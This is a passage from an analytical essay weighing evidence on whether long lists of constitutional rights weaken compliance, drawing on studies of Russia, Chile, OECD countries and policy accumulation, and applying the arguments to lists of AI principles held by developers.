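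The best-known example is the trial of Pussy Riot, a feminist punk group that performed a protest against President Putin in a Moscow cathedral in 2012. The court treated the performance as an attack on believers' right to worship, not as political speech, and sentenced the main performers to two years in penal colonies. A year later, parliament made it a crime to offend believers' feelings, with a penalty of up to three years in prison, and described the law as a defence of freedom of conscience. Officials used other clauses in similar ways:

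- They defended the return of criminal penalties for libel in 2012 as protection of human dignity.
- They defended the 2013 ban on "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors as protection of children and the family.
- In 2017 parliament decriminalised a first offence of battery within the family if the victim didn't need hospital treatment. The law's main author called the family "an autonomous, sacrosanct unit" and argued that state intrusion would violate the constitution.

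The dispute over minority languages took longer to resolve. The constitution lets Russia's republics establish their own state languages, and several made them compulsory in schools. Opponents argued that this violated pupils' right to education. In 2004 the Constitutional Court weighed the two claims and upheld compulsory Tatar lessons in Tatarstan, because schools there taught as much Russian as Tatar. After Putin said in 2017 that nobody should have to learn a language that isn't their own, prosecutors began inspecting schools. In 2018 parliament made the lessons voluntary, citing free choice, and they typically shrank to two hours a week.

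These examples show convincingly that a government can use one right as an excuse to restrict another, but they are weaker evidence that the number of rights was to blame. In the language dispute, minority languages won in 2004 and lost in 2018 under the same constitutional clauses. The difference was the government's determination to create a single national identity. A long list of rights may have given officials more excuses to choose from, but it didn't determine whether they looked for one.

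A shorter list also seems unlikely to have stopped them. Freedom of religion, the right used against Pussy Riot, is traditional, and a short constitution would very likely contain it. The clauses on family and children fit the theory better, since a drafter who wanted a short list might well leave them out. But Russia's constitution also has a general clause that allows the state to limit rights in order to protect morality, health, state security and the rights of others. Chilton and Versteeg report that parliament routinely copies this wording into restrictive laws and that courts then accept the laws because the wording matches. A government with such a clause doesn't need a competing right to justify restrictions. When a state-controlled company took over NTV, the main independent television station, in 2001, officials didn't invoke any right and presented the takeover as a business dispute.

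The timing doesn't fit the statistics either. Russia's score fell from −1.20 to −1.80 within about ten years of 1993, but nearly all the cases in which officials successfully set one right against another date from 2012 or later. Russia fought two wars in Chechnya during those ten years, with the killings and disappearances that the score measures. The score mostly doesn't cover free speech, women's equality and minority languages, the three areas in the case study. So the mechanism that Chilton and Versteeg describe can't explain much of the fall in Russia's score, and the case gives little reason to think it explains the average fall across the other long constitutions.

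A single case chosen because it fits the theory can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. It would help to examine an authoritarian government with a short list, to see whether having fewer rights to cite made repression harder, and a country with a long list and a good record. Some related research suggests that the tactic doesn't require a long list. According to I•CON's summary, an article by Vladislava Stoyanova in the same issue as Versteeg's survey examines how states before the European Court of Human Rights defend restrictions on rights by citing their duty to protect rights. The convention that this court applies contains far fewer rights than the constitutions in the long group.

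### What Chileans expected from a longer list

Chilton and Versteeg's survey suggests that voters see no drawback to long lists of rights, which may explain why drafters keep writing them even if they do harm. The firm Clint questioned 4,046 Chileans for the survey on 16 and 17 August 2022, less than three weeks before a referendum on a draft constitution. According to the Center for Constitutional Design's *Voters Reject Proposed Chilean Constitution*, the draft would have guaranteed more than 100 rights, more than any other national constitution. The scholar Richard Albert placed it only among the ten longest. Voters rejected it, with 38.1% in favour.

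Half of the respondents read short arguments for and against long lists and then chose a side. Of these, 76.8% thought that more rights were better, although most of the full sample didn't intend to vote for the draft. The other half chose the number of rights that they thought would go with the best protection:

| Number of rights | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 18.1% |
| 40 | 29.6% |
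| 60 | 17.8% |
| 80 | 31.7% |

The most common answer was 80, but just over half of respondents chose 40 or fewer, which is below the median for existing constitutions. Chileans therefore seem less enthusiastic about longer lists when the question mentions numbers. Respondents also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed mildly that countries with more constitutional rights have better records (6.7, where the midpoint is 5.5), and about as much that countries with more specific constitutions do (6.6).

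Chilton and Versteeg also used the survey to run an experiment, asking respondents to imagine a country whose constitution already contained a right to health care or to gender equality. They told respondents that the country was considering five, ten, 15 or 20 new rights, chosen at random, and asked how health spending or gender equality would change over the next ten years. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, the average was 3.14 for health spending and 3.60 for gender equality. Respondents gave much the same answers whether the country was adding five rights or 20.

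So respondents didn't expect a large addition to hurt an existing right more than a small addition would. We can't easily tell whether they thought additions helped, because no group heard about a country that added nothing, and people who expected health spending to rise anyway would also have answered above 3. The sample was also unusual. About 63% of respondents were under 35, compared with roughly 35% of Chilean adults at the last census, and nearly half had a university degree.

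The survey measures beliefs about long lists, not their effects, so it can't confirm or refute dilution. It does help explain why lists grow when the public takes part in writing them. Chile's draft also came out of a crisis. A rise in metro fares set off mass protests in 2019, and after about a month the main parties agreed to start work on a new constitution. If voters had approved the draft and Chile's rights record had then worsened, researchers would have needed to work out whether the long list or the earlier unrest was responsible.

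## Is a long list a cause of weak compliance or a sign of it?

Many countries, like Chile, rewrite their constitutions because something has gone wrong. The same trouble may cause both a long list of rights and poor compliance with them. This selection argument is a challenge for anyone who wants to shorten a list of AI principles, because a shorter list improves compliance only if the length was weakening it.

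Selection alone can produce a large gap in compliance between countries with long lists and those with short ones. Suppose 100 stable countries keep 90% of their promises and 100 troubled ones keep 60%, and length has no effect on either group. If 20 of the stable countries and 80 of the troubled ones write long lists, average compliance is 66% among countries with long lists and 84% among those with short ones. A researcher who can't tell the stable countries from the troubled ones could attribute this 18-point gap to length, even though shortening a list wouldn't improve any country's compliance.

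### Which states write long texts?

Repressive states may tend to write longer constitutions. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt note in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?* (2024) that a government under pressure from its citizens or from foreign donors may find it easier to add articles to the constitution than to change its policies. They also cite Zachary Elkins's research on Latin America since 1860, which found that leaders who overstayed their term limits were much more likely to draft a new constitution than leaders who respected them. In such cases, leaders can already be disregarding the constitution before they write a new one.

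Repression can't explain much of the worldwide pattern, though, because democracies list more rights on average than non-democracies. Distrust is a better candidate. In *Constitutions Unentrenched*, Versteeg and Zackin (2016) studied the periods in which different regions moved away from constitutions that were hard to change. Each time, they found that drafters wrote very specific provisions and kept updating them to limit the discretion of the people who would interpret and apply the text. A review on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, describes this as popular distrust of elite institutions, including courts, legislators and the executive. If people who expect officials to cheat write longer constitutions, and their officials do cheat more, then length will predict weak compliance even if it doesn't cause it.

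Trust between ordinary citizens seems to matter too. High-trust societies tend to write short constitutions, just as business partners who trust each other can sign a short contract that leaves out many contingencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Notstandsverfassungen*, found the same pattern in the sections on emergency powers. Their earlier work, on about 110 countries, found no clear relationship between a country's wealth when it wrote its constitution and the length of the text, which is a reason to doubt that poverty makes constitutions long.

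But Bjørnskov and Voigt add that high-trust societies write less detail without covering fewer topics. Low trust may explain why one country uses 40,000 words to cover what another covers in 10,000, but it doesn't obviously explain why one constitution has 80 rights and another has 20. It could explain part of that difference, because counts of rights also partly reflect detail, as with long equality clauses.

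The remaining possible cause of weak compliance is that the state is new. Recent constitutions cover more topics than old ones, so a long list often belongs to a country with young institutions. Metelska-Szaniawska (2021), in *Post-socialist constitutions*, examined countries in Europe and Asia that adopted new constitutional frameworks after 1989. She traced the gap between text and practice to democratization, political conflict, and the age and comprehensiveness of the constitution. These factors are hard to separate, since a country in political transition may write a comprehensive constitution because of the transition.

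She also found that in some of these countries the constitution served as a blueprint. A state that has just promised independent courts and free media may need years to build them, and it has more left to build if it has promised more. If practice later catches up, a comparison made soon after adoption will overstate the harm of a long list. However, larger gaps between promise and practice did make the constitution less effective as a commitment.

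### Long constitutions in richer democracies

The best-known argument that long constitutions do harm concerns economies rather than rights. *When more is less*, by Tsebelis and Nardi, summarises their study of 32 OECD members. They chose this group because its members are committed to democracy and the rule of law, so a constitution's text is likely to bind the government. They measured total word count and words per topic, and found that countries with longer or more detailed constitutions had lower GDP per capita, even after controlling for investment, education and natural resources. Countries with longer constitutions also had more corruption.

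The mechanism they propose is close to the opposite of dilution, since long constitutions do damage because governments obey them. Their example is Greece, whose 1975 constitution prohibits the privatisation of universities and so ruled out one option when the country needed to restructure its spending after 2009. They also noticed that more detailed constitutions were harder to amend and yet changed more often. This fits their account because few politicians would go through a difficult amendment procedure to remove a provision they could safely ignore.

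Tsebelis and Nardi had data for only one year and acknowledge that they can't tell whether corruption lengthens constitutions or the reverse. They suggest that honest drafters who distrust politicians might write more to restrain them, or that corrupt interest groups might get their privileges written into the text. In both cases the corruption comes first, so both are forms of selection.

Tsebelis later repeated the analysis with more countries in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*. His estimates relate the logarithm of income to the logarithm of length, so they translate into the difference in GDP per capita that goes with a doubling of the word count:

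| What the model controls for | Democracies in the sample | GDP per capita when the text is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 97 | 26% lower |
| Education, natural resources, trade and investment | 70 | 14% lower |
| The same, plus corruption | 70 | 2% lower (not significant) |

The relationship between long constitutions and low incomes nearly disappears after controlling for corruption. The regression can't distinguish between two explanations for this. Corruption may cause both long constitutions and low incomes, so that length is only a sign of the problem. Or long constitutions may encourage corruption, which then reduces incomes. In that case, controlling for corruption would hide a real effect of length.

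Tsebelis finds Adam Brown's study of US states more convincing than his own comparison of countries. Brown followed every state except Alabama over twenty years. States with longer constitutions tended to have lower GDP per capita, higher unemployment, more inequality and less policy innovation. Past length also helped predict later economic results, but not the reverse. This pattern, called Granger causality, concerns prediction and timing. It counts against the idea that bad economic results make constitutions longer, but a third factor could still lengthen the text first and hurt the economy afterwards. Brown found no link between length and corruption. But constitutions from 1870 to 1900, when people mistrusted the political elite, were longer, so distrust may be that third factor.

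Pavlik, Jahan and Young (2023) tested the corruption link more directly in *Do longer constitutions corrupt?*. They took five countries that had replaced their constitutions with much longer ones, and compared each with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the change. The results were mixed and gave no clear evidence that length increases corruption. Corruption rose in Venezuela after its 1999 constitution, but Hugo Chávez also became president that year, and the method can't separate the effects of the two.

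### Wording and compliance in 94 democracies

Unlike these studies, *Watch out for words* (Lewkowicz, Fałkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured whether governments keep their constitutional promises, using the compliance index built by Gutmann and colleagues. The study used software to score the wording of English versions of the constitutions in force in 94 democracies in 2019, and found that compliance was higher where the text was shorter.

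Every country in the sample is a democracy, so dictatorship can't explain the result, but other differences between countries could. Lewkowicz and colleagues controlled for legal tradition, socialist history, the age of the constitution and how often it had changed. They didn't control for income, corruption or trust, all of which correlate with length in other studies. They warn that their estimates probably suffer from omitted variables and selection bias, and they don't present the results as causal.

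They also found higher compliance where the wording was more negative. Negative wording usually means more text about prohibitions and penalties and less about freedoms and guarantees. The software scores each word and averages the scores on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). In one section of Spain's constitution, the right to enjoy a suitable environment scores 0.411, and the clause on punishing those who damage it scores −0.400. Lewkowicz and colleagues think the pattern fits a deterrence model, in which people comply because they fear sanctions.

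That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The relationship disappears in the models that include either of two measures of reading difficulty. The software's word scores also come from non-legal writing, and it presumably scores "crime" as negative whether a clause punishes crimes or protects people accused of them. And constitutional penalties often apply to citizens, as in Spain's environmental clause, so they give the government little reason to comply.

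A third measure, subjectivity, is meant to capture how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. It had almost no correlation with length, although scholars often assume that longer constitutions are more precise. Lewkowicz and colleagues illustrate this with the articles on free expression in Iceland's and Poland's constitutions. Iceland's article allows restrictions to protect public order, state security, health, morals or the rights of others, if they are necessary and "in agreement with democratic traditions". It scores 0.64 out of 1. Poland's article only guarantees the freedom to everyone and scores 0, even though Poland's constitution is almost five times as long.

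The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because it compares Iceland's limitation on the right with Poland's statement of the right. Article 31 of Poland's constitution also allows the state to restrict rights, including free expression, for reasons much like Iceland's. Lewkowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a general clause elsewhere in a constitution can qualify a right that looks absolute. To know how far a constitution protects a right, a reader therefore has to read the whole document, which is harder when it is long.

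Lewkowicz and colleagues also used two machine-learning models, and word count was the most important variable in both. One was a decision tree, which sorts countries by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the other was a random forest, which combines many such trees. The tree explained 100% of the variation in compliance and the forest 87%, compared with 23% to 30% for the basic regressions.

These figures are high because Lewkowicz and colleagues deliberately overfitted the models, training them on all 94 countries with no test set. A decision tree with enough splits will put nearly every country on its own branch, so it can reproduce the training data without finding a general pattern. The ranking shows that word count is useful for sorting these countries, but it doesn't show that the models could predict compliance in a country outside the data, let alone what would happen if a country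 shortened its text.

Lewkowicz and colleagues also counted the words in constitutions rather than the promises. Their result is consistent with dilution, but they would have found the same thing if wordy constitutions with few rights had the worst compliance.

### Compliance after a new constitution

The evidence hardest for the critics to explain comes from Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt's study of what happens when countries adopt new constitutions. Using data on 175 countries since 1900, they tracked compliance from five years before each adoption to five years after. New constitutions contained, on average, more than one additional rule out of the 14 in the compliance index, whereas the number should have fallen if governments were simply removing inconvenient limits. In the year after adoption, the compliance index also rose by 0.061 more than it otherwise would have.

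Gutmann and colleagues call the improvement sizable and find that it persists for several years. On an index with a standard deviation of 1, however, 0.061 is a small change, and politics seems to matter more than the text:

- **Democratization** goes with a rise of 0.202 in the index, about three times the effect of a new constitution.
- **Countries that were autocracies after the change** showed no significant improvement.
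- **Countries that were already democracies** went on improving at about the same pace as before, with no visible extra gain from the new constitution.

Only countries that were becoming democracies clearly departed from their earlier trend. Gutmann and colleagues still find an effect of a new constitution, of 0.066, when they control for changes in democracy and for coups. But a transition to democracy usually takes longer than a year, and a control for the year in which a country crosses the threshold may miss much of it. Some of the effect attributed to the constitution could still be due to the transition.

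The index gives half a point for silence, which could also account for a rise of this size, because a government that writes down a freedom it already respects gains another half point without changing its behaviour. If the index runs from breaking all 14 rules to keeping all 14, that half point is worth about 0.14. A single new promise with a 72% chance of being kept would then produce an expected rise of 0.06. The result still suggests that governments keep more of these new promises than they break, which is some evidence against additions being mostly empty, but weaker evidence that governments started treating people better.

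The timing raises another doubt. The index fell by an estimated total of 0.076 over the two years before adoption and the year of adoption, then rose by an estimated 0.078 over the following two years. None of the three yearly falls is statistically significant by itself, so the dip may be noise. If it is real, much of the improvement is a recovery from the crisis that led to the new constitution.

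Amendments had only small and temporary effects on compliance, but they also left the average number of core rules unchanged. Many of them presumably dealt with other matters, such as elections or the powers of parliament, so we can infer little from this result about what happens when a country adds a right.

### Can both findings be right?

This rise in compliance seems to contradict Chilton and Versteeg's finding that protection does worse after very long lists, but the results are easier to reconcile given how differently the two studies work.

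| | Gutmann and colleagues | Chilton and Versteeg |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Compliance with 14 rules, if the constitution promises them | Killings, torture and similar abuses, whatever the constitution promises |
| Comparison | Adopting a new constitution or not | Adopting a long list of rights or a shorter one |
| Years after adoption | Five, with the clearest gain in the first | Ten |
| Constitutions | Since 1900 | 1951 to 2008 |

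The most important difference between the two studies is their comparison groups. All the countries in Chilton and Versteeg's event study adopted a new constitution, so any benefit of adopting one cancels out when the two groups are compared. Both teams could be right if protection improves after new constitutions in general but improves less after long ones.

The time windows may matter as well. Gutmann and colleagues suggest that a new constitution helps compliance because the media cover it, citizens learn what it contains, and foreign governments watch what happens next. That attention tends to fade. A brief period of better compliance followed by years of neglect would fit both results, although Gutmann and colleagues found no significant decline in compliance in the third, fourth or fifth year.

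The studies' different outcome measures don't fully explain why their results conflict. The compliance index is broader than the Human Rights Score, so one could rise while the other fell. But Gutmann and colleagues found increases in all four of their groups of rules, including the one that overlaps with the Human Rights Score.

The bigger obstacle is that an index of 14 core rules can't measure growth from 40 rights to 80. The average constitution already contains about nine of the 14, so only about five more can be added. If a country doubles its list from 40 to 80, at least 35 or so of the new rights will fall outside the index, and the government could ignore them all without lowering its score. The index would show damage to the core rules themselves, which is the effect expected from dilution. But detecting that effect would require separating the countries that added many rights from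 those that added few, and Gutmann and colleagues treated all new constitutions alike.

### How to tell a cause from a sign

Petersen and Chatziathanasiou's *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law* stresses the difference between describing a pattern and explaining it. More correlations between length and compliance would add only to the description. Separating dilution from selection requires evidence of how well a country keeps its existing promises after it adds new ones for reasons unrelated to its ability to keep them, because the two explanations predict different results in that case.

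A researcher could start with existing data, taking only the core rules that appear in both a country's old constitution and its new one, and checking whether compliance with them fell further in countries that added more rights overall. Because both constitutions contain these rules, the half point for silence would not affect the result. The researcher would also need to compare countries that rewrote their constitutions after a revolution only with each other, and do the same for peaceful reformers. If compliance with the older promises held up equally well after large and small additions, that would be evidence against dilution.

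Even then, the countries adding the most rights might have been in worse trouble than they looked. A stronger design would use lists that became long for reasons unrelated to compliance. Countries often copy provisions from others with the same legal tradition, so a study could test whether those that copied from a long model complied less. But legal tradition probably affects compliance in other ways too. In the sample of 94 democracies, countries with Scandinavian legal origins had higher compliance than those with French origins, even after Lewkowicz and colleagues controlled for word count.

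Close referendums would be better because a place where 50.5% of voters approve a new right is probably very similar to one where 49.5% do, but only the first ends up with a longer list. Chile's vote was far from close, and national referendums on whole constitutions are too rare, but American states vote on constitutional amendments much more often. Researchers could collect close votes on amendments to add a right, then compare how courts and officials treated the older rights in the following years where the amendment passed and where it failed. This would directly test the critics' claim that each addition makes the rest easier to ignore. However, each vote would add only one or two rights, so the effect might be too small to detect without a great many votes.

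## How could adding principles weaken the ones already there?

An effect could be real but too small to show up in a handful of referendums, and researchers would find it more easily if they knew what to look for. Critics of long lists have described four ways a new principle could weaken the old ones. It could use up part of a fixed enforcement budget, or give powerful people an excuse for breaking another principle. It could also make it harder to agree that somebody has broken a promise, or make firm rules look like aspirations. The critics were writing about constitutions, treaties and public policy, but all four ideas also apply to AI.

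### The same budget for more duties

Chilton and Versteeg treat a constitutional right as a priority that the law imposes on the government. Many rights cost money to uphold, including some that seem to require only restraint. The right to a lawyer at trial, for example, does little for a poor defendant unless the state pays for the lawyer. If drafters turn every social goal into a right, every goal becomes a priority, and the government has to choose among them anyway.

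Suppose a regulator can carry out 100 inspections of AI developers a year, and each inspection checks one duty. With five duties, the regulator can check each one 20 times a year, but with 25 it can check each one only four times. If it oversees 50 developers, the chance that a given developer is inspected on a particular duty falls from 40% to 8%. A company that skipped its bias tests would then be a fifth as likely to be caught.

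This calculation assumes a fixed budget, an equal split and one duty per visit, and any of these assumptions could be wrong. Legislators may pay for more inspectors when they add duties. An inspector reading a developer's test records may be able to check for bias and security flaws in the same visit, and if every visit covered five duties, each duty on a list of 25 would again get 20 checks. A regulator may also keep checking the most important duties as often as before and neglect the rest. The number of inspections also doesn't measure compliance, because some developers would comply without any.

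Most lists of AI principles have no inspectors whose time extra principles could stretch, so the scarce resource is probably the time of the developer's own staff. A safety team of ten that has to produce evidence on 25 principles may do a poor job on all of them. That would weaken compliance only if the company was already trying to follow the principles.

The best evidence on fixed budgets comes from research on policy accumulation, the tendency of governments to add policies faster than they remove them. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2024) tracked environmental and social policy in 21 OECD countries from 1976 to 2018. For each field, they measured the share of possible pairings of a target, such as ozone, and an instrument, such as a tax or ban, that appeared in national law. In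 Portugal's environmental policy, that share rose from 2% to 33%. They compared this growth with an index of administrative capacity, which includes merit-based hiring and the ability to collect taxes.

The number of policies grew while the capacity to carry them out largely stagnated, and policies were generally less effective where the gap between the two was wider. The gap was smaller where the ministries that make policies also bear the cost of implementing them, and where the bodies that implement policies have a say in their design. The index measures each country against the sample average, so it can show that capacity is falling behind but not how much capacity would be enough.

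Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues (2020), in *The more the better*, used a similar grid to ask whether environmental rules improve the environment. They studied 13 European countries from 1980 to 2010, when the number of rules grew very quickly. France, for instance, went from ten combinations of target and instrument in 1980 to 113 in 2005. Adding rules did not improve environmental performance by itself, but it did where administrative capacity also grew.

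If capacity stays flat and extra rules achieve nothing, officials may be neglecting the old rules to enforce the new ones, which would be dilution, or they may be ignoring the new rules and enforcing the old ones as before. A measure of overall performance doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can't establish that the old rules were weakened.

A change in American pollution policy comes closer to a direct test. When the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced its Acid Rain Program, administrators redirected their enforcement efforts, and inspections fell significantly at industrial sites that the programme didn't cover. The new duty drew enforcement away from older ones, although fewer inspections need not mean more pollution. England's Environment Agency went further after years of new duties and budget cuts, and decided to ignore pollution incidents with little or no impact.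 Its officers objected that they usually couldn't tell how serious an incident was without going to see it. Because of the budget cuts, the decision can't be attributed to the new duties alone.

Agencies also differ in what they neglect. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Bureaucratic Overload and Organizational Policy Triage*, call these choices policy triage and describe several ways of making them. An agency worried about its legal duties may deal with the oldest policies first, one worried about politicians may favour the newest or most prominent, and one that wants quick results may pick the simplest. Dilution in the critics' sense requires an agency to neglect its older duties, which is only one of these possibilities.

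Not every agency reaches the point of triage. Knill and colleagues expect less of it where politicians can't shift the blame for failures, where the agency can win extra money, and where its staff are committed to making the policies work. *The United Kingdom* (2026), a later chapter of the same book, describes The Pensions Regulator as a near-anomaly that has managed the growth in its rules effectively.

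### More pairs, more excuses

Two reasonable principles can conflict. Suppose a company that sells hiring software has promised both fairness and privacy. Researchers ask it to test whether the software rejects more applicants from ethnic minorities, and the company answers that it would have to collect data on applicants' ethnicity, which its privacy principle forbids. The company may be sincere, or it may prefer not to know the result.

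Longer lists contain more pairs that could conflict in this way. Each of *n* principles can pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting like this includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Five principles make ten pairs and 25 make 300, so a list five times as long has thirty times as many possible conflicts between two principles. Chilton and Versteeg's account of Russia relies on conflicts of this kind, and they cite a 2013 article by Jacob Mchangama and Guglielmo Verdirame on the general point. They also give the example of a government that excuses its failure to protect the environment by citing its duty to lift people out of poverty.

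The number of pairs exaggerates the problem, because most pairs never conflict and a company needs only one good excuse. A better question is how likely a company is to find one. Suppose that each of the other principles on a list has a 5% chance, independently of the rest, of supplying a plausible excuse for breaking the fairness principle. The chance of at least one excuse is then:

- with 5 principles, 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%
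- with 25 principles, 1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%
- with 80 principles, 1 − 0.95⁷⁹ ≈ 98%

Going from five principles to 25 does far more damage than going from 25 to 80, because a company with 25 principles probably already has its excuse. A chance lower than 5% would spread the damage more evenly, but no value would concentrate it in the longest lists. This pattern doesn't fit well with Chilton and Versteeg's event study, where the difference was significant only when the long group was limited to unusually long constitutions.

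The calculation also treats all principles as equally useful to someone looking for an excuse, but one broad principle may be enough. A company that has promised to "promote innovation" could cite that promise against nearly any safeguard that delays a product, so a list of five principles that includes it may offer more excuses than a list of 25 narrow ones.

Courts in many countries deal with competing rights through proportionality review. They ask whether the government had a legitimate reason for restricting a right, and whether the restriction went further than that reason required. If a court could review the hiring company's excuse, it would probably accept privacy as a legitimate reason. But it might find that refusing to run the test at all went too far, because the company could have asked applicants for consent or let an outside auditor hold the data.

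Under proportionality review, politicians still set the priorities, but they have to give reasons, and a court can reject bad ones. Extra principles then create more disputes but not necessarily more successful excuses. Chilton and Versteeg accept that this kind of review might prevent the harm they describe, and they mention Germany's post-war constitution, as scholars often portray it, as an example. The review depends on the government obeying the court, whereas a company with a voluntary list of AI principles normally judges its own excuses.

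### Disagreement about what counts as a violation

Principles that no court enforces depend on people who are willing to object together. The political scientist Barry Weingast described this problem in an influential 1997 model. In the model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, and can safely abuse one group if the other stays out of it. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance fails unless both join in, so each will resist only if it expects the other to. A constitution can help by setting limits on the ruler in advance, so that both groups recognise the same act as a violation and each knows that the other does too.

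Chilton and Versteeg add that the line between constitutional and unconstitutional conduct is less clear when a government cites the constitution to justify its actions. Similarly, an AI company might promise outside testing before every release, release a model without it, and then cite its principle of sharing the benefits of AI widely. Some customers may accept this justification and not object.

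A modest loss of clarity can make a company much less likely to back down. Suppose the company backs down only if its employees, its business customers and outside researchers all object. If each group has a 90% chance of seeing the release as a broken promise, and they judge independently, all three will object 73% of the time. If each group's chance falls to 60%, all three will object only 22% of the time.

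The argument's weak point is its assumption that adding principles makes violations less clear. The law professor Eric Posner made this case against human rights treaties in 2014. With only a few rights, he argued, it would be simple enough to tell whether a state complies, but with many, governments can pick which ones to work on. That is true of an overall verdict, since it is harder to say whether a company is "responsible" when it has kept 15 promises and broken 10 than when it has kept four and broken one.

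However, a single promise is no harder to judge when it is listed with 24 others. Anyone can see whether a company published its test results before a release. If the public reacts to particular broken promises rather than to a company's general reputation, precise wording should matter more than list length.

### Hopes next to rules

Chilton and Versteeg imagine a constitution that puts the ban on torture next to a right to locally produced nutritious food and a right to enjoy the city. Officials who see the last two as wishes may come to see the ban the same way. An AI developer's list might likewise put a promise to benefit all of humanity next to a promise to let outside experts test each model before release. Engineers know that nobody will be fired for breaking the first promise, and some may conclude that the testing is optional too.

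Adding principles can weaken the existing ones only if people fail to distinguish between kinds of promises that lawyers treat as different. The OECD, for example, divides constitutional rights into those that courts can enforce strongly, those that they can enforce weakly, and those that are only aspirational. Violating any of them can have legal or political consequences, but these differ in how certain and severe they are.

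Leibovitch and Stremitzer (2022), in *Aspirational Rules*, tested a related idea in an experiment and found that an overambitious goal can reduce effort on other goals. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Leibovitch, Stremitzer and Versteeg (2019), describes the set-up. They recruited 369 people online, most of whom promised, for a flat fee, to count the 1s in tables of digits, transcribe words from the Greek alphabet, and give some of 100 coins to a stranger. These participants all had the same goals for the words (20) and the coins (between 60 and 80, depending on the run), but their goal for the tables was either a realistic 15 or an unrealistic 50. A small third group had no goals.

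| | No goals | 15 tables | 50 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables counted, on average | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| Words transcribed, on average | 5.1 | 11.5 | 9.4 |
| Kept the promise on words | n/a | 48% | 33% |
| Kept the promise on coins | n/a | 66% | 64% |

People with the unrealistic goal counted fewer tables and were also less likely to keep their promise on the words, although that promise was the same for everyone. Tiredness probably doesn't explain this, because they had done less counting before they reached the words. The proceeds of each task went to a different recipient, so participants couldn't make up for poor effort on one task by giving the same recipient more through another. On the coins, the difference between the groups was not significant. Leibovitch and colleagues suggest that people may want to keep at least one promise and choose the easiest.

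The experiment is good evidence that one unreasonable demand can affect a reasonable one, but it provides little evidence about list length, because everyone with goals had exactly three. Leibovitch and colleagues extend the result to constitutions by suggesting that a document with very many rights becomes unrealistic as a whole. That is possible, but a list of three hard promises can be less realistic than a list of 25 easy ones. People with the unrealistic goal also still transcribed nearly twice as many words as people with no goals, so an overambitious list may be worse than a modest one but better than no list.

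### Are there too many rights?

The complaint that rights have multiplied too far is older than any of these studies. Theilen traces it at least to reactions to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The philosopher Maurice Cranston argued in 1967 that including welfare rights in the declaration pushed all human rights towards "the twilight world of utopian aspiration". In 1991 the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon worried that turning ever more interests into rights might trivialise essential rights without doing much for the new causes.

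Theilen complains that the inflation objection has no criteria for choosing between rights. Its supporters must therefore already know which rights are "real", so the objection assumes what it has to show. Theilen finds that in practice they mostly object to welfare rights and other claims that would challenge free markets, so the objection tends to protect the existing order while sounding neutral.

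Even counting the rights is difficult. People who live near an airport could demand a new right to sleep well, or argue that night flights violate their existing rights to health and private life. Both demands might lead to the same protection, but only the first would make the list longer.

Theilen is persuasive about the choice of which rights to cut but doesn't examine compliance, so the argument doesn't show whether adding rights does harm. Researchers can study that question without deciding which rights are real.

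Dixon and Landau's summer 2026 article *Utopian Constitutionalism* makes a more conditional criticism. They don't object to ambitious constitutions as such, but they think a constitution becomes utopian when its promises lack public support or institutions that could carry them out. They contrast Colombia's fairly successful 1991 constitution with Chile's failed 2022 draft. They fear that empty promises can divert effort from other reforms and leave people disillusioned with democratic constitutions altogether, which are different harms from dilution.

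Dixon and Landau recommend resisting rights inflation, but they also want more ways of enforcing rights outside the courts. By their reasoning, 25 AI principles backed by staff, money and deadlines could be safer than five with no backing.

They also note that writing an aspiration into a constitution can give social movements something to rally around. New principles may therefore bring new defenders, some of whom will also help the old principles. If a developer added a principle on the working conditions of the people who label its training data, trade unions would have a reason to monitor the company. They would need information to do this, so they would also have an interest in its older principle of transparency. This seems most likely where the people who benefit are already organised, as union members are.

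### What would count against each explanation?

The four explanations predict different things, so evidence could rule out some of them and leave others standing.

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Checks on older principles fall after an addition, and recover if the budget grows to match | Checks hold steady on a flat budget |
| Competing principles | Companies that break older principles defend themselves by citing the added ones | Companies cite principles that were already there, or offer no principle at all |
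| Unclear violations | People who read a longer list disagree more about whether the same conduct breaks a promise | They agree just as often with a short list |
| Rules read as hopes | Adding vague aspirations lowers compliance with firm rules, while adding firm rules doesn't | Both kinds of addition have the same effect, or neither has any |

The last two would be easy to test. Researchers could describe an untested release to several hundred people, give half of them a list of five principles and the other half a list of 25 that includes those five, and ask whether the company broke its word. They could also repeat the experiment with tables and words, keeping every goal realistic and varying the number of tasks from three to ten.

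Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If a limited enforcement budget is the problem, adding inspectors would help as much as cutting principles. If principles compete, drafters could state which one takes priority. If violations are unclear, the principles need more precise wording, which may make the document longer. And if people mistake rules for hopes, a developer could keep all the hopes but move them to a separate document.

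## Which constitutional rights are kept, and why?

These remedies change the wording of a promise, its rank or the means of enforcing it, and none depends on a shorter list. Constitutions provide evidence on such changes because the same government often keeps one right and breaks another. List length can't explain that difference, since both rights are on the same list.

*Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* summarises Chilton and Versteeg's research on which constitutional rights governments keep. The research began with a 2016 article on up to 186 countries and led to a 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, before their 2025 study of rights inflation. They found that rights to unionize, form political parties and practise a religion are associated with better treatment in practice. Rights to free speech, free movement, education and healthcare aren't, and neither is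 a ban on torture.

### What they compared

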